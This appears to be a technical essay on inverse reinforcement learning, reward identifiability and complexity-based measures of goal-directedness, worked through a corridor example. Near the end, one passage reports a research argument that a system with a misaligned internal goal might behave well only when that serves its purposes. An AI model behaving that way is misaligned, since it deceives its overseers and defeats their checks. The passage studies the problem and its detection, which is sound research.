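An observer can sometimes also ask a person which of two outcomes they prefer. The most informative questions are about lotteries over trajectories, such as a choice between leaving the corridor in ten moves for certain and a coin toss between leaving in two moves and never leaving. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent preferences over lotteries determine a person's utilities up to a positive scale and an added constant. Here the utility of a trajectory is its return. Skalse and colleagues identify the changes to the reward that rescale or shift returns in this way: positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every start state, and any change to the reward for moves the agent can never make.

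The condition on start states matters when there are several. If episodes can begin at state 0 or state 2, the sparse reward gives a return of 0.729 for walking right from 0 and 0.9 for walking right from 2. Under the reward shaped with (3, 1, 4, 2, 0), the returns are −2.271 and −3.1, so shaping reverses which start is preferred. An agent can't act on that preference, because it doesn't choose where it starts, but a person can state it.

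Choices between lotteries can also distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution. On the slippery floor, a reward of 0 for getting out and 4 for slipping gives the same behaviour as the sparse reward. But someone with that reward would rather slip once and then leave than leave at the first attempt, while someone with the sparse reward would prefer the opposite.

| Data | What they leave open |
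|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Q-values | S'-redistribution |
| The return of every trajectory | Shaping with a potential of 0 at start states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at start states, scaling, and rewards for unreachable moves |
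| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible moves |

In the last row, the judge's errors surprisingly reveal more about the reward. This judge errs more often when the two returns are close, with a probability given by a known formula. If the judge repeatedly compares a single move with doing nothing, the frequency of each answer gives the exact reward for that move. A judge who never errs reveals only which option is better, which may not be enough to find the optimal policy in a random environment.

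Combining sources of information about a reward helps when their ambiguities differ. Q-values rule out shaping, and returns rule out S'-redistribution on transitions the agent can reach, so using both leaves much less ambiguity than using either alone.

### The policy as its own reward

For a maximum-entropy agent, one member of the class can be read straight off the behaviour. Let Q(s, a) be the expected value of taking action a, with future entropy bonuses included. The value of a state is then

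V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the actions, and the agent chooses each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s)].

The expression in the last bracket is the original reward after shaping with the potential V. Assigning this average to every outcome of the action is an S'-redistribution. So (1/β) log π(a|s) is itself a reward that produces the policy π.

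The table works this out for the sparse reward with β = 10. The values can exceed 1 because they include the entropy bonus.

| State | V(s) | Chance of going left | Log-policy reward, right | Log-policy reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.853 | 43% | −0.056 | −0.085 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 31% | −0.037 | −0.118 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 23% | −0.026 | −0.147 |
| 3 | 1.020 | 18% | −0.020 | −0.170 |

For example, the final move earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1.020 = −0.020, which is a tenth of the logarithm of 0.82, the chance of going right. With the log-policy reward, every state has the value 0, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The agent therefore only needs to consider the immediate reward.

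Cao and colleagues prove that every other reward consistent with π can be obtained from this one by choosing any number v(s) for each state and adding v(s) minus the discounted expected v of the next state. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and v is the agent's value function under that reward. Counting the unknowns also shows that n values are free. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n values undetermined. In the corridor there are eight rewards, four independent probabilities and four free values.

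The log-policy reward exists for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whether or not the agent has a goal in any interesting sense. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, when restricted to log-policy rewards, is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the data, so inferring a reward this way adds nothing to copying the behaviour.

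Their paper also extends the identifiability theorem from finite environments to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Shaping is still the only ambiguity, apart from changes to the reward in situations that occur with probability zero.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the result to earlier work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people making a series of choices. In those models the person always picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices have the same probabilities as a maximum-entropy agent's. So a record of states and actions can't show whether an apparent mistake is a real one or a sensible response to something hidden.

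Some methods try to learn the reward and the potential separately. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, for example, trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from an imitator's. Kang shows that even when the training succeeds perfectly, the classifier has learnt only log π. Separating the reward from the potential requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that each move has only one possible outcome.

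### Picking one reward from the class

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called the "anchor", in each state. A well-known study of when to replace bus engines used replacement as the anchor and took its payoff as given. Kang explains how to recover the remaining rewards, and the corridor illustrates the method.

Suppose the observer assumes that going left always earns 0. Then the value of a state is 0.9 times the value of the state to its left, minus (1/β) log π(left|s). At state 0, where going left keeps the agent in place, this gives V(0) = 0.9V(0) + 0.085, so V(0) is about 0.853. The observer can then compute the other values one by one, and they match the table. Adding V(s) − 0.9V(s') to the log-policy reward for each right move gives 0 at states 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at state 3, which is exactly the sparse reward.

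If the observer instead assumes that going right always earns 0, the same data give the sparse reward's advantage function, which has four unequal entries instead of one. The behaviour supports both answers equally, so the difference in length comes entirely from the choice of anchor.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. Another special case makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. Each rule selects exactly one reward from the class. To find it, one estimates the policy by ordinary classification and then solves a linear equation for the values. A second recent paper, by van der Laan and colleagues, uses the same family of rules and adds methods to compute confidence intervals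 for the results.

Both papers also point out that choosing a representative is often unnecessary. In a fixed environment with a fixed discount rate, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the log-policy reward is enough to compare any two policies. It can also predict how much an agent would gain or lose if some of its options disappeared. The choice of representative matters when the environment or discount rate changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself, for example to measure a goal's complexity.

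### More than one environment

Watching the same agent in different conditions can narrow the class. Cao and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour at two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to an added constant.

Observing behaviour at a second discount rate helps identify the reward, because a reward shaped to produce the same behaviour as the sparse one at γ = 0.9 no longer does so at 0.5. For a maximum-entropy agent, each discount rate leaves four unknown values in the corridor, so two rates give eight unknowns. The reward for each of the eight moves must be the same at both rates, which gives eight equations. These have a single solution, with no undetermined constant because the exit has a fixed value of 0.

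New environments help in the same way only if the reward depends on just the state and action, as it does in Cao and colleagues' paper. If the reward depends on the move from s to s', shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount rate, so observing more of them can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. For example, when rewards are attached to moves, the sparse and shaped agents both take the shortcut from state 0 to the exit. If rewards are attached to actions instead, going left from state 0 still earns the sparse agent 0 and the shaped agent −0.3, wherever it leads. The sparse agent then ignores the shortcut and walks right, because that earns 0.729 instead of 0. The shaped agent takes the shortcut, because −0.3 is better than the −0.81 it can get by going right.

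*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which Amin and Singh consider superficial, arises because the same reward can be written in different ways. Experimental ambiguity arises from observing the agent in too few environments. If the observer can choose any environments, the number needed to find a reward on d states to within an error ε grows only as log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments to this bound.

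Being able to choose environments freely is a strong assumption, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies weaker ones. A machine acts for the same person in one task after another and learns each time it surprises them by acting worse than they would have. The paper bounds the total number of surprises even if the machine cannot choose the tasks. It also gives guarantees for a machine that can change the rewards of a task but not its environment.

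### Using a learnt reward somewhere new

A reward learnt in one environment can fail badly in another, even if the learner had unlimited data and the right model of the agent. This can happen even if the slippery floor only partly dries out. Suppose the learner learns a reward of −20.8 for getting out and 87.2 for slipping. While going right succeeds 80% of the time, its expected reward is 0.8, the same as under the true reward, so the learnt reward fits the behaviour perfectly. If the success rate rises to 90%, the expected reward falls to −10 under the learnt reward but rises to 0.9 under the true one.

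Any other number could have replaced −10. The rewards for getting out and for slipping are two unknowns, and each set of probabilities gives one equation. Because the two sets differ, the equations always have a solution. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the new probabilities differ in enough states, the learnt reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Their conclusion applies to any data that can be computed from Q-values, including every policy an observer could watch.

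The failure occurs only if the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S'-redistribution is impossible, although shaping can still cause its own problems, as it did with the shortcut. Restricting the reward in this way is an assumption about the agent that data from one environment can't test. The data also provide no evidence against the rewards −20.8 and 87.2, so an observer who prefers 1 for getting out and 0 for slipping needs a reason other than fit, such as simplicity.

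## Should one minimise over the class, sum over it or pick a fixed representative?

All rewards in a class fit behaviour equally well, but in the corridor their lengths range from 11 bits to more than 88. The complexity of a goal therefore has to be a property of the whole class. Three natural ways to define it all use the environment E (the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount rate) and K(R | E), the length of the shortest program that prints the reward R given E as input.

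- The class complexity, K_min, is the smallest K(R | E) of any reward in the class.
- The summed complexity, K_sum, gives each member the weight 2^−K(R | E), adds up the weights and takes −log₂ of the total.
- The canonical complexity, K_can, is K(R | E) for one particular member, which a canonicalisation selects. A canonicalisation is a fixed rule that maps every reward in a class to one and the same representative.

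Supplying E makes the descriptions of some goals very short. The description of the corridor already specifies which state ends the episode, so "give reward 1 for entering the terminal state" has the same length however long the corridor is. A reward for reaching state 613 of 1,024 needs about ten more bits to identify the state.

Defining a class's complexity as that of a typical member would not work. Multiplying the sparse reward by a number with a thousand random digits gives another member of its class, which takes more than 3,000 bits to describe, and adding digits increases this without limit. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that only finitely many objects have a complexity below any given bound, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than that. Every class is infinite, so all but finitely many of its members have a complexity at or above the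 bound.

Another option is to draw members of the class at random and average their description lengths. If the descriptions are self-delimiting, this average is at least the entropy of the distribution the members are drawn from. For the random potentials in the 1,024-state corridor, that entropy is 3,072 bits, which measures how widely the potentials vary and is unrelated to the goal of leaving the corridor.

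### Why the three definitions agree

The three definitions give the same number up to a constant under two conditions. The first is that all rewards, transition probabilities and discount rates are rational, so that a program can handle them exactly. This matters because a canonicalisation may have to check whether two actions are exactly tied, and no program can decide in general whether two computable real numbers are equal.

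The other condition is that K is defined using only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end. This version is called prefix complexity. No self-delimiting program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality their weights add up to at most 1. With ordinary programs, the sum would be infinite. An ordinary program can print n times the sparse reward using about log₂ n bits plus a constant, so the weights for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on shrink only like 1, 1/2, 1/3. A self-delimiting program also has to encode the length of n, and the extra bits make the total finite.

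The argument needs a computable canonicalisation. For the ordering class, a program can compute the optimal value of every state, shape the reward using these values as the potential, average the shaped reward over the outcomes of each action and divide by the largest penalty, if there is one. This gives the advantage function at a fixed scale. In the five-state corridor, going right gets 0 everywhere, and going left gets about −0.384, −0.81, −0.9 and −1 in states 0 to 3. In a finite environment, the program can find the exact optimal values by trying every deterministic policy and solving a set of linear equations for each. Let a be the length of this program in bits.

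The representative is a member of the class, so K_min cannot be larger than K_can. The sum includes the weight of the simplest member, so K_sum cannot be larger than K_min.

In the other direction, one can run the canonicaliser on the output of the shortest program for the simplest member. The combined program prints the representative, so K_can is at most K_min + a.

Even when summed, the infinitely many long members don't outweigh the simplest one. To see why, suppose a computer is fed random bits from coin tosses. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so the computer prints some member of the class with probability at least 2^−K_sum. If the tosses first spell out the canonicaliser, which has probability 2^−a, and then a program for any member, the computer prints the representative. Random bits therefore produce the representative with probability at least 2^−a × 2^−K_sum.

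The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved, limits this probability from above. It states that random bits produce an object x with a probability of at most 2^d × 2^−K(x), where d does not depend on x. Applied to the representative, this gives K_can ≤ K_sum + a + d. Putting the inequalities together,

K_sum ≤ K_min ≤ K_can ≤ K_sum + a + d.

The derivation uses only the coding theorem, the definitions and the existence of a canonicaliser. It also works for the optimal-policy class, where the canonicaliser can print −1 for each non-optimal action and 0 for the rest, although the class is then about as complex as the policy itself.

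*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* considers a string with three shortest programs and four that are one bit longer, which together have five times the weight of one shortest program. By the coding theorem, this factor has an upper limit that holds for strings of any length, because a string that many programs print must also have a short program. A single program can run all the others in parallel, keep a running total of the weight behind each output, and assign short codewords to outputs with large totals. For rewards, this means that a class has at most 2^(k + a + d) members within k bits of its simplest one.

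Here the theorem has to hold with E as an input. Vitányi found that the literature referred to this conditional version without a complete proof, and supplied one in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012). The weights must come from programs that receive E. The theorem fails if one instead divides the joint weight of R and E by the weight of E, as in the usual definition of conditional probability. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) adds that the constants depend only on the choice of computer, not on x or the side information, so the same a and d work for every finite environment, including every corridor.

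### Where the agreement fails

The constants may be larger than the differences we want to measure. A program that solves a small decision problem and rescales the result might take a few hundred characters of Python, or a few thousand bits, while a plain list of all eight rewards in the five-state corridor takes 64 bits. So the theorem doesn't help with the choice between 11 bits and 88. It becomes useful in a corridor of a million states, where a random potential with eight possible values per state takes three million bits.

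Choosing a better language would not remove the problem for good. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that, for any object, some language encodes it as the single symbol "0", and that the constant between two languages can be arbitrarily large. The paper gets round this by calling a language reasonable if certain basic operations add at most c bits to a description, for a c that seems intuitively small. The same definition would work here, with canonicalisation as the basic operation. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* mentions a more ambitious attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to weight computers by how easily other computers emulate them, so that unnatural ones would count for little. He proved that the required weighting does not exist on the set of all computers.

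The order K_sum ≤ K_min ≤ K_can holds in any code. The crude code, which lists the non-zero entries of a reward, shows how far apart the three can be. Its 8 bits per value can cover the range from −12.8 to 12.7 in steps of 0.1. The class of the sparse reward then has 127 members that give a positive reward at the exit and zero elsewhere, with values from 0.1 to 12.7. Each takes 11 bits, so their total weight is 127 × 2^−11, or about 2^−4, and the rest of the class adds almost nothing.

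| Measure in the crude code | Five-state corridor | 1,024 states before the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 bits | 12 bits |
| Simplest member | 11 bits | 19 bits |
| Representative with left moves at 0 | 11 bits | 19 bits |
| Representative with right moves at 0 | The code cannot write it | More than 11,264 bits |

The sum is seven bits lower than the minimum because those seven bits only encode the size of the payment, which does not affect behaviour. The last two rows use the two anchors from the bus-engine method as canonicalisations, with the scale fixed, so they measure the sparse reward and the scaled advantage function. The advantage function has a penalty in every state, and in the long corridor, naming the penalised moves takes 11,264 bits, not counting their values. A general-purpose language does not need to list them one by one, since each penalty is 0.9 times the one to its right,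 except at state 0. In a restricted code, the choice of representative can affect K_can far more than the goal does.

The minimum also depends on the code. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, which looks for the most readable member of a class, recommends trying several measures of readability, because a reward can be easy to read if it is sparse or if it varies smoothly. It then shows the user the best member by each measure.

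K is uncomputable, so calculating a number requires a substitute, such as counting only programs that finish within a time limit. The minimum over the class and the complexity of a fixed representative still agree under this change, because running a canonicaliser on the simplest member gives the representative, as long as the time limit leaves room for the extra work. The sum may no longer agree with them. The proof of the coding theorem relies on computations of any length, and *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) calls it unclear how to extend the proof to programs with a time limit. For randomised programs that run in polynomial time, *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) reports partial progress, but no optimal coding theorem beyond one restricted class of distributions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and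 Deep Learning* (2025) notes more generally that complexity with limits on time and memory lacks the universal properties of K. With a computable measure, a class with many fairly short members might therefore have a much larger total weight than its simplest member suggests.

Leaving out E causes another kind of failure. Suppose the agent's chance of slipping when it tries to go right is drawn at random from eight values, separately for each state of the 1,024-state corridor. Listing these chances takes 3,072 bits. The sparse reward doesn't depend on them, but the advantage function does, and someone who has it can recover nearly all of them by working along the corridor from state 0. A program that prints the advantage function without receiving E therefore needs about 3,000 more bits than one that prints the sparse reward, so the gap can be as large as the description of the environment.

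The canonicalisations in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) depend on the transition probabilities, because they remove S'-redistribution, which is defined by those probabilities. *STARC* does not treat this as a serious limitation, since a learning agent can always sample transitions. Sampling is enough to estimate how far apart two rewards are, but it is less useful for counting bits, because two samples give slightly different representatives, and writing down the random error in either one takes extra bits. A canonicalisation that ignores the transition probabilities avoids this problem, but it can only remove shaping and scaling.

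### Summing over goals in practice

Orseau and colleagues sum over goals in their test of whether a system is an agent or a device. For each goal, they calculate the probability that an agent with that goal, making occasional errors, would take the observed actions. They multiply this by the goal's prior weight and add up the results. The total is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and they compare it with a similar total over devices.

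All rewards in an optimal-policy class predict the behaviour equally well in this model, so the calculation only uses their combined weight. If the weights are 2^−K, the class gets 2^−K_sum. The sparse reward has 2^77 times the weight of the shaped one in the crude code, but that ratio only affects how posterior probability is divided between the two, not whether the system counts as an agent.

In their balloon experiments, each of the four goals had a weight of 1/4. When a system went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classed as a device, by odds of more than 200 million to 1. A third system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, and was still classed as an agent. A fourth headed for one balloon and then turned to another. A sum over single goals explained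 this path worse than the device explanations did, but a sum over sequences of goals, with a penalty for each switch, explained it far better.

Equal weights would give too much of the prior to goals with many synonyms on the list. With 96 shaped copies of the magenta reward on the list, for example, the magenta balloon would get 97% of the prior and each of the others 1%. Weights that fall with length prevent this, because long synonyms add very little to a class's total weight. The weights for goals also have to fall fast enough relative to the weights for devices. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that penalises devices for computing time as well as length. Their model doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit divides the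 weight by four.

Xu and Rivera's measure of goal-directedness also sums over rewards, since a policy can arise from any reward that makes it near-optimal. If they drew rewards uniformly, a policy's probability would reflect the volume of its reward class, with dense and sparse rewards counting equally. Drawing only sparse rewards favours policies with a short explanation.

In a simple version for the long corridor, exactly one of the 2,048 moves gets a reward, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance of a positive reward at the exit is 1 in 4,096, or 2^−12. Picking an action at random in each state would produce "always go right" with a probability of only 2^−1,024. The policy is therefore at least 2^1,012 times as likely under sparse rewards as under random actions. In the five-state corridor both probabilities are 1 in 16, so the same calculation guarantees no advantage.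 This procedure never generates the shaped reward, but an agent with that reward still gets full credit because the sparse reward is in the same class.

### When the agent stores a shaped reward

Suppose two robots walk the long corridor, each planning its moves from a reward stored in memory. One stores the sparse reward and the other stores the randomly shaped one. An engineer who inspected them would find a one-line rule in the first and a table of about 3,000 bits in the second. K_min, K_sum and K_can are nevertheless the same for both robots, so minimising over the class seems to erase a real difference between them.

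The difference is real, but the robots make the same move in every state. They would still do so if someone rearranged the corridor, as long as each reward stayed attached to its move and episodes ended only at the exit. Any measure that takes only this behaviour as input must give both robots the same number, so the objection applies to every behavioural measure, whichever of the three definitions it uses.

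The robots could still behave differently at another discount rate, or if they had to learn their policies. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* acknowledges this limitation. Someone who cares about such cases should count them as part of the behaviour and use a smaller class, so that minimising over it no longer treats the two robots as equivalent.

One could also examine an agent's internals directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that watching behaviour may not be enough, because a system with a misaligned internal goal might behave well whenever that serves its purposes. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal representations. This concern is different from the one about the robots. A system that behaves well only when that serves its purposes would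 behave badly in other circumstances, so its reward belongs to a different class from the one its overseers hope for, even if they have not seen those circumstances. No circumstances would reveal such a difference in the shaped robot's behaviour.

A model's internal activations might still reveal whether it was trained on sparse or dense rewards. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, some with a training signal from one random token per sequence and others with a signal from every token. A classifier trained on the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds, and it also worked on models fine-tuned on a second set of problems. However, the two signals were not shaped versions of each other, so the result doesn't show that equivalent rewards leave different traces in the activations.

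The right number depends on what it will be used for. A robot's 3,000-bit table is no more informative than the sparse reward for predicting what the robot will do in a new corridor, but the table is needed to predict what will happen when an engineer edits it or changes the discount rate. In that case, the table's length is a fact about the robot's mechanism, like the size of its program, and need not reflect the complexity of its goal.

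### A goal and its opposite

A reward and its negative have nearly the same complexity. Adding one instruction that flips every sign turns a program for R into a program for −R, so K(R | E) and K(−R | E) differ by at most a small constant. In the crude code, a reward of 1 at the exit and a reward of −1 at the exit both take 11 bits, even though the first makes it best to leave as quickly as possible and the second makes it best never to leave.

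Numerical closeness is also a poor guide to whether two rewards rank policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues observe that a small multiple of a reward is close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. They also note that multiplying a reward by a large positive number moves it far from the original without changing the ranking. The classes allow only positive scaling because negative scaling reverses the ranking, which would put the wish to leave and the wish to stay in the same class.

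An observer who knows that the agent maximises its reward can easily determine the reward's sign. "Always go right" is the best policy for a reward of 1 at the exit and the worst for a reward of −1. The sign is harder to determine when the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's biases and errors. For any planner p they define an opposite planner, which treats each reward as p would treat its negative. The opposite planner with the reward −R therefore produces the same policy as p with R. Someone who walks out of the corridor might want to leave and plan well, or might want to stay and choose the worst possible policy for it.

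The two explanations are about equally simple, since flipping two signs turns one into the other. Watching the person in more environments would not help either, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. If a machine trying to help the person settled on −R, it would work to keep them in the corridor.

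A measure of goal-directedness can have the same blind spot. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a policy by how much better a goal predicts it than random guessing does. For each achievable level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that reaches it, then use whichever of these policies best predicts the agent. In their example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. It scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does.

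MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the goal by any nonzero number, even a negative one, does not change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. They see some sense in this, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For those who disagree, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random choice. In the corridor, an agent that always went right would then get a positive score for the reward of 1 at the exit and a negative score for the reward of −1.

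## Does the simplest reward still say more than the policy itself?

Taking the shortest reward in an equivalence class removes the differences in length that shaping and scaling create. One can then compare that reward with the agent's policy, and treat a large gap in length as a sign that the agent has a goal. The size of the gap depends on how one measures the policy. In the 1,024-state corridor, the sparse reward takes 19 bits in the crude code and a lookup table for the policy takes 1,024. But the policy is "always go right", which one line of a program can produce. If one measures both the reward and the policy by their shortest programs, the gap closes.

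### Why the gap closes

In a finite environment E, the rewards that share the same list B of optimal actions in each state form an optimal-policy class. A planner is a program that computes the optimal actions for a given reward and environment, so it turns any reward R in the class into B. If the planner is p bits long, then K(B | E) is at most K(R | E) + p for every R in the class, including the shortest.

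In the other direction, a short program can turn B into a reward of 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. That reward belongs to the class, just as "−1 for going left" did in the corridor. If the program is w bits long, then

K(B | E) − p ≤ K_min ≤ K(B | E) + w.

Because neither p nor w depends on the environment or the goal, the class complexity equals the complexity of the optimal behaviour up to a constant. No reward in the class can have a much shorter description than the policy, because adding "do whatever is best for this reward" to the reward's description gives a description of the policy.

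In a maze with a million junctions, the list of correct turns may look random. But given the map, the goal "reach the exit" determines every turn, so the shortest program that outputs the turns is about as short as the goal. That program might take a very long time to run, but K doesn't depend on running time.

The minimum still separates some agents from others. Suppose we choose an agent's policy by tossing a coin for each of the 1,024 states to decide whether it always goes left or right there. Nearly all such policies take about 1,024 bits to describe, so any reward that makes one of them the only optimal policy needs about as many. "Always go right" has a much smaller minimum, but so does "always go left", which leaves the agent bumping into the wall forever. The minimum measures how simple the behaviour is, so it can be as low for a simple mechanism with no goal as for an agent with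 a simple goal.

Maximum-entropy agents give the same result. The rewards that fit such an agent differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and one of them is the log-policy reward, which a short program can compute from the policy. A planner that takes the entropy bonus into account recovers the policy from any of these rewards. Given β, the shortest reward and the policy therefore have the same complexity up to a constant. (Logarithms are usually irrational, so a program here has to supply its numbers to any requested precision.)

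### What the ordering class adds

An ordering class can contain far more information than the optimal policy does. Suppose that going right in the long corridor earns 0, and going left incurs a penalty, a whole number from 1 to 8 drawn at random for each state. Always going right is the only optimal policy, whatever the penalties are. The advantage of going left in each state is minus the penalty there. Since all members of an ordering class have proportional advantage functions, anyone who has one member can recover the penalties up to a common scale. Nearly all draws take about 3,072 bits to describe, so the shortest member of the ordering class also takes about that many, while the optimal policy takes very few.

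The extra bits record how bad each mistake would be. An agent that never makes mistakes doesn't reveal this information, but a maximum-entropy agent does, because it goes left less often where going left is a worse mistake. The maximum-entropy policy itself takes about 3,000 bits to describe.

Using the ordering class doesn't restore the gap that was supposed to indicate a goal. Each ordering class lies inside an optimal-policy class, so its shortest member cannot be shorter than the shortest member of the larger class. Using a finer class can make a goal more complex than the policy, but never much simpler.

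### The wrapper objection

Vanessa Kosoy ran into this problem when she tried to define goal-directed intelligence. She had to exclude rewards that only restate the policy, and also contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster. She considered requiring the policy to be much more complex than the reward and the beliefs. If complexity meant only description length, this would exclude every policy that a program can compute from the reward and beliefs, because "the optimal policy for this reward and these beliefs" is already a description of the policy. She solved this by using a measure of complexity that counts computation as well as length.

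In the online discussion of this proposal, a commenter described a wrapper, a small program that turns any policy into a reward function that rewards the agent only while it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. The wrapper adds very few bits, so it seemed that any policy could count as pursuing a reward. Kosoy replied that her definition requires the reward to take far fewer bits to describe than the policy. A wrapped policy takes about as many bits as the policy itself, so it gives a score of about zero.

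The commenter was not convinced, and argued that anything that compresses the reward would also compress the policy, since one can be derived from the other. The policy could therefore never need a much longer description than the reward. Kosoy answered that this is true of wrapper rewards but not of all rewards.

Their disagreement depends on how complexity is measured. With K and a known finite environment, the commenter's conclusion holds for every reward, because the planner recovers the policy from other rewards just as unwrapping recovers it from a wrapper. Kosoy's answer needs a measure that penalizes running the planner.

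### Goal-directed intelligence

In Kosoy's definition, a policy π chooses actions on the basis of everything the agent has done and observed so far. A utility function U adds up the discounted rewards, and a prior ζ represents the agent's initial beliefs about how the environment will respond. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, for a positive number g, if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

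C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity, including computation, and D is a penalty for unusual beliefs. The inequality means that any policy as successful as the agent's has a complexity at least g greater than the total for the agent's goal and beliefs.

To calculate C, Kosoy represents a policy or utility function as a machine with finitely many internal states. A logic circuit determines what the machine does at each step, and a program writes out the circuit. The cost has five parts:

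| Part of the cost | How it is measured |
|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program |
| Precomputation time | Logarithm of the program's running time |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program uses |
| Computation time | Logarithm of the circuit's size |
| Computation space | The circuit's depth or the logarithm of the number of internal states, whichever is larger |

C is the sum of a term for each part. For a policy, precomputation corresponds to training and computation to running the trained policy. Because C uses the logarithm of the number of steps, searching for an answer adds about as much to C as storing it. A search through 2^n candidates takes around 2^n steps, which adds about n to C, the same as writing down n bits.

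For example, suppose a lock opens only for a 40-bit code. The agent has a test for the right code, but can find the code only by testing candidates one by one. A reward for opening the lock at the first attempt has a short description. A policy that earns it must either store the 40 bits or search through 2^40 codes in advance, which also adds about 40 bits if each doubling of computing time adds 1 bit. The policy is therefore about 40 bits more complex than the reward, so g can be as high as about 40. Under K the difference disappears, because the search program is only a few lines long.

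On Kosoy's measure, the policy "always go right" scores about zero for the goal of leaving the corridor, because the policy is as simple to describe as the goal. Comparing the sparse reward with a lookup table suggested that this agent had a goal, but an agent scores well on Kosoy's measure only if its behaviour is hard to work out.

The reference prior ζ₀ gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra unit of complexity. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large if ζ gives very little weight to possibilities that have substantial weight under ζ₀, and infinite if ζ gives them none. Kosoy intends it to measure the complexity of the agent's beliefs, but it seems to understate that complexity. If ζ gives half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a single contrived environment, the divergence is at most 1 bit, however complicated that environment is. The contrived environment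 could penalize every departure from an arbitrary policy. The definition would then add almost nothing for beliefs that make the policy look purposeful, although it counts the full complexity of a reward that does the same.

### How the formula minimises over a class

Kosoy's formula finds the cheapest equivalent reward without a separate step. For given beliefs ζ, the largest g that a utility function U supports is

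(the smallest C(π′) among policies at least as good as π) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) − C(U).

If two utility functions rank all policies the same way, the same policies are at least as good as π under both, so the first term is the same. D doesn't depend on U, so their scores can differ only through C(U), and the function with the lower C(U) scores higher. The definition takes the highest score over all utility functions, so it uses the member of each ordering class with the lowest C(U). For example, shaping the sparse reward with random potentials only adds to C(U), so the shaped version never determines the score.

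The formula uses only the set of policies at least as good as π, not the whole ranking. If π is optimal, these are the optimal policies, and the formula minimises over the whole optimal-policy class. If π is imperfect, the formula can distinguish rewards within that class. For example, the two coin-tossing agents in the five-state corridor rank in opposite orders under the sparse reward and "−1 for going left", so the set of policies at least as good as the agent that tosses at state 3 is different for each reward.

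Replacing C with K in a known finite environment would bring back the collapse. The policy that the planner computes for U is at least as good as π and takes at most K(U | E) + p bits to describe, so g could not exceed p for any reward.

### An uncomputable prior

Kosoy later found a way to use K by changing the prior. Kosoy's unbounded definition keeps the same inequality, but replaces C with K and uses the Solomonoff prior as ζ₀. This prior is an uncomputable mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. The proof of the collapse relies on a program that computes an optimal policy from the reward and the environment, and such a program need not exist when the agent's beliefs are an uncomputable mixture.

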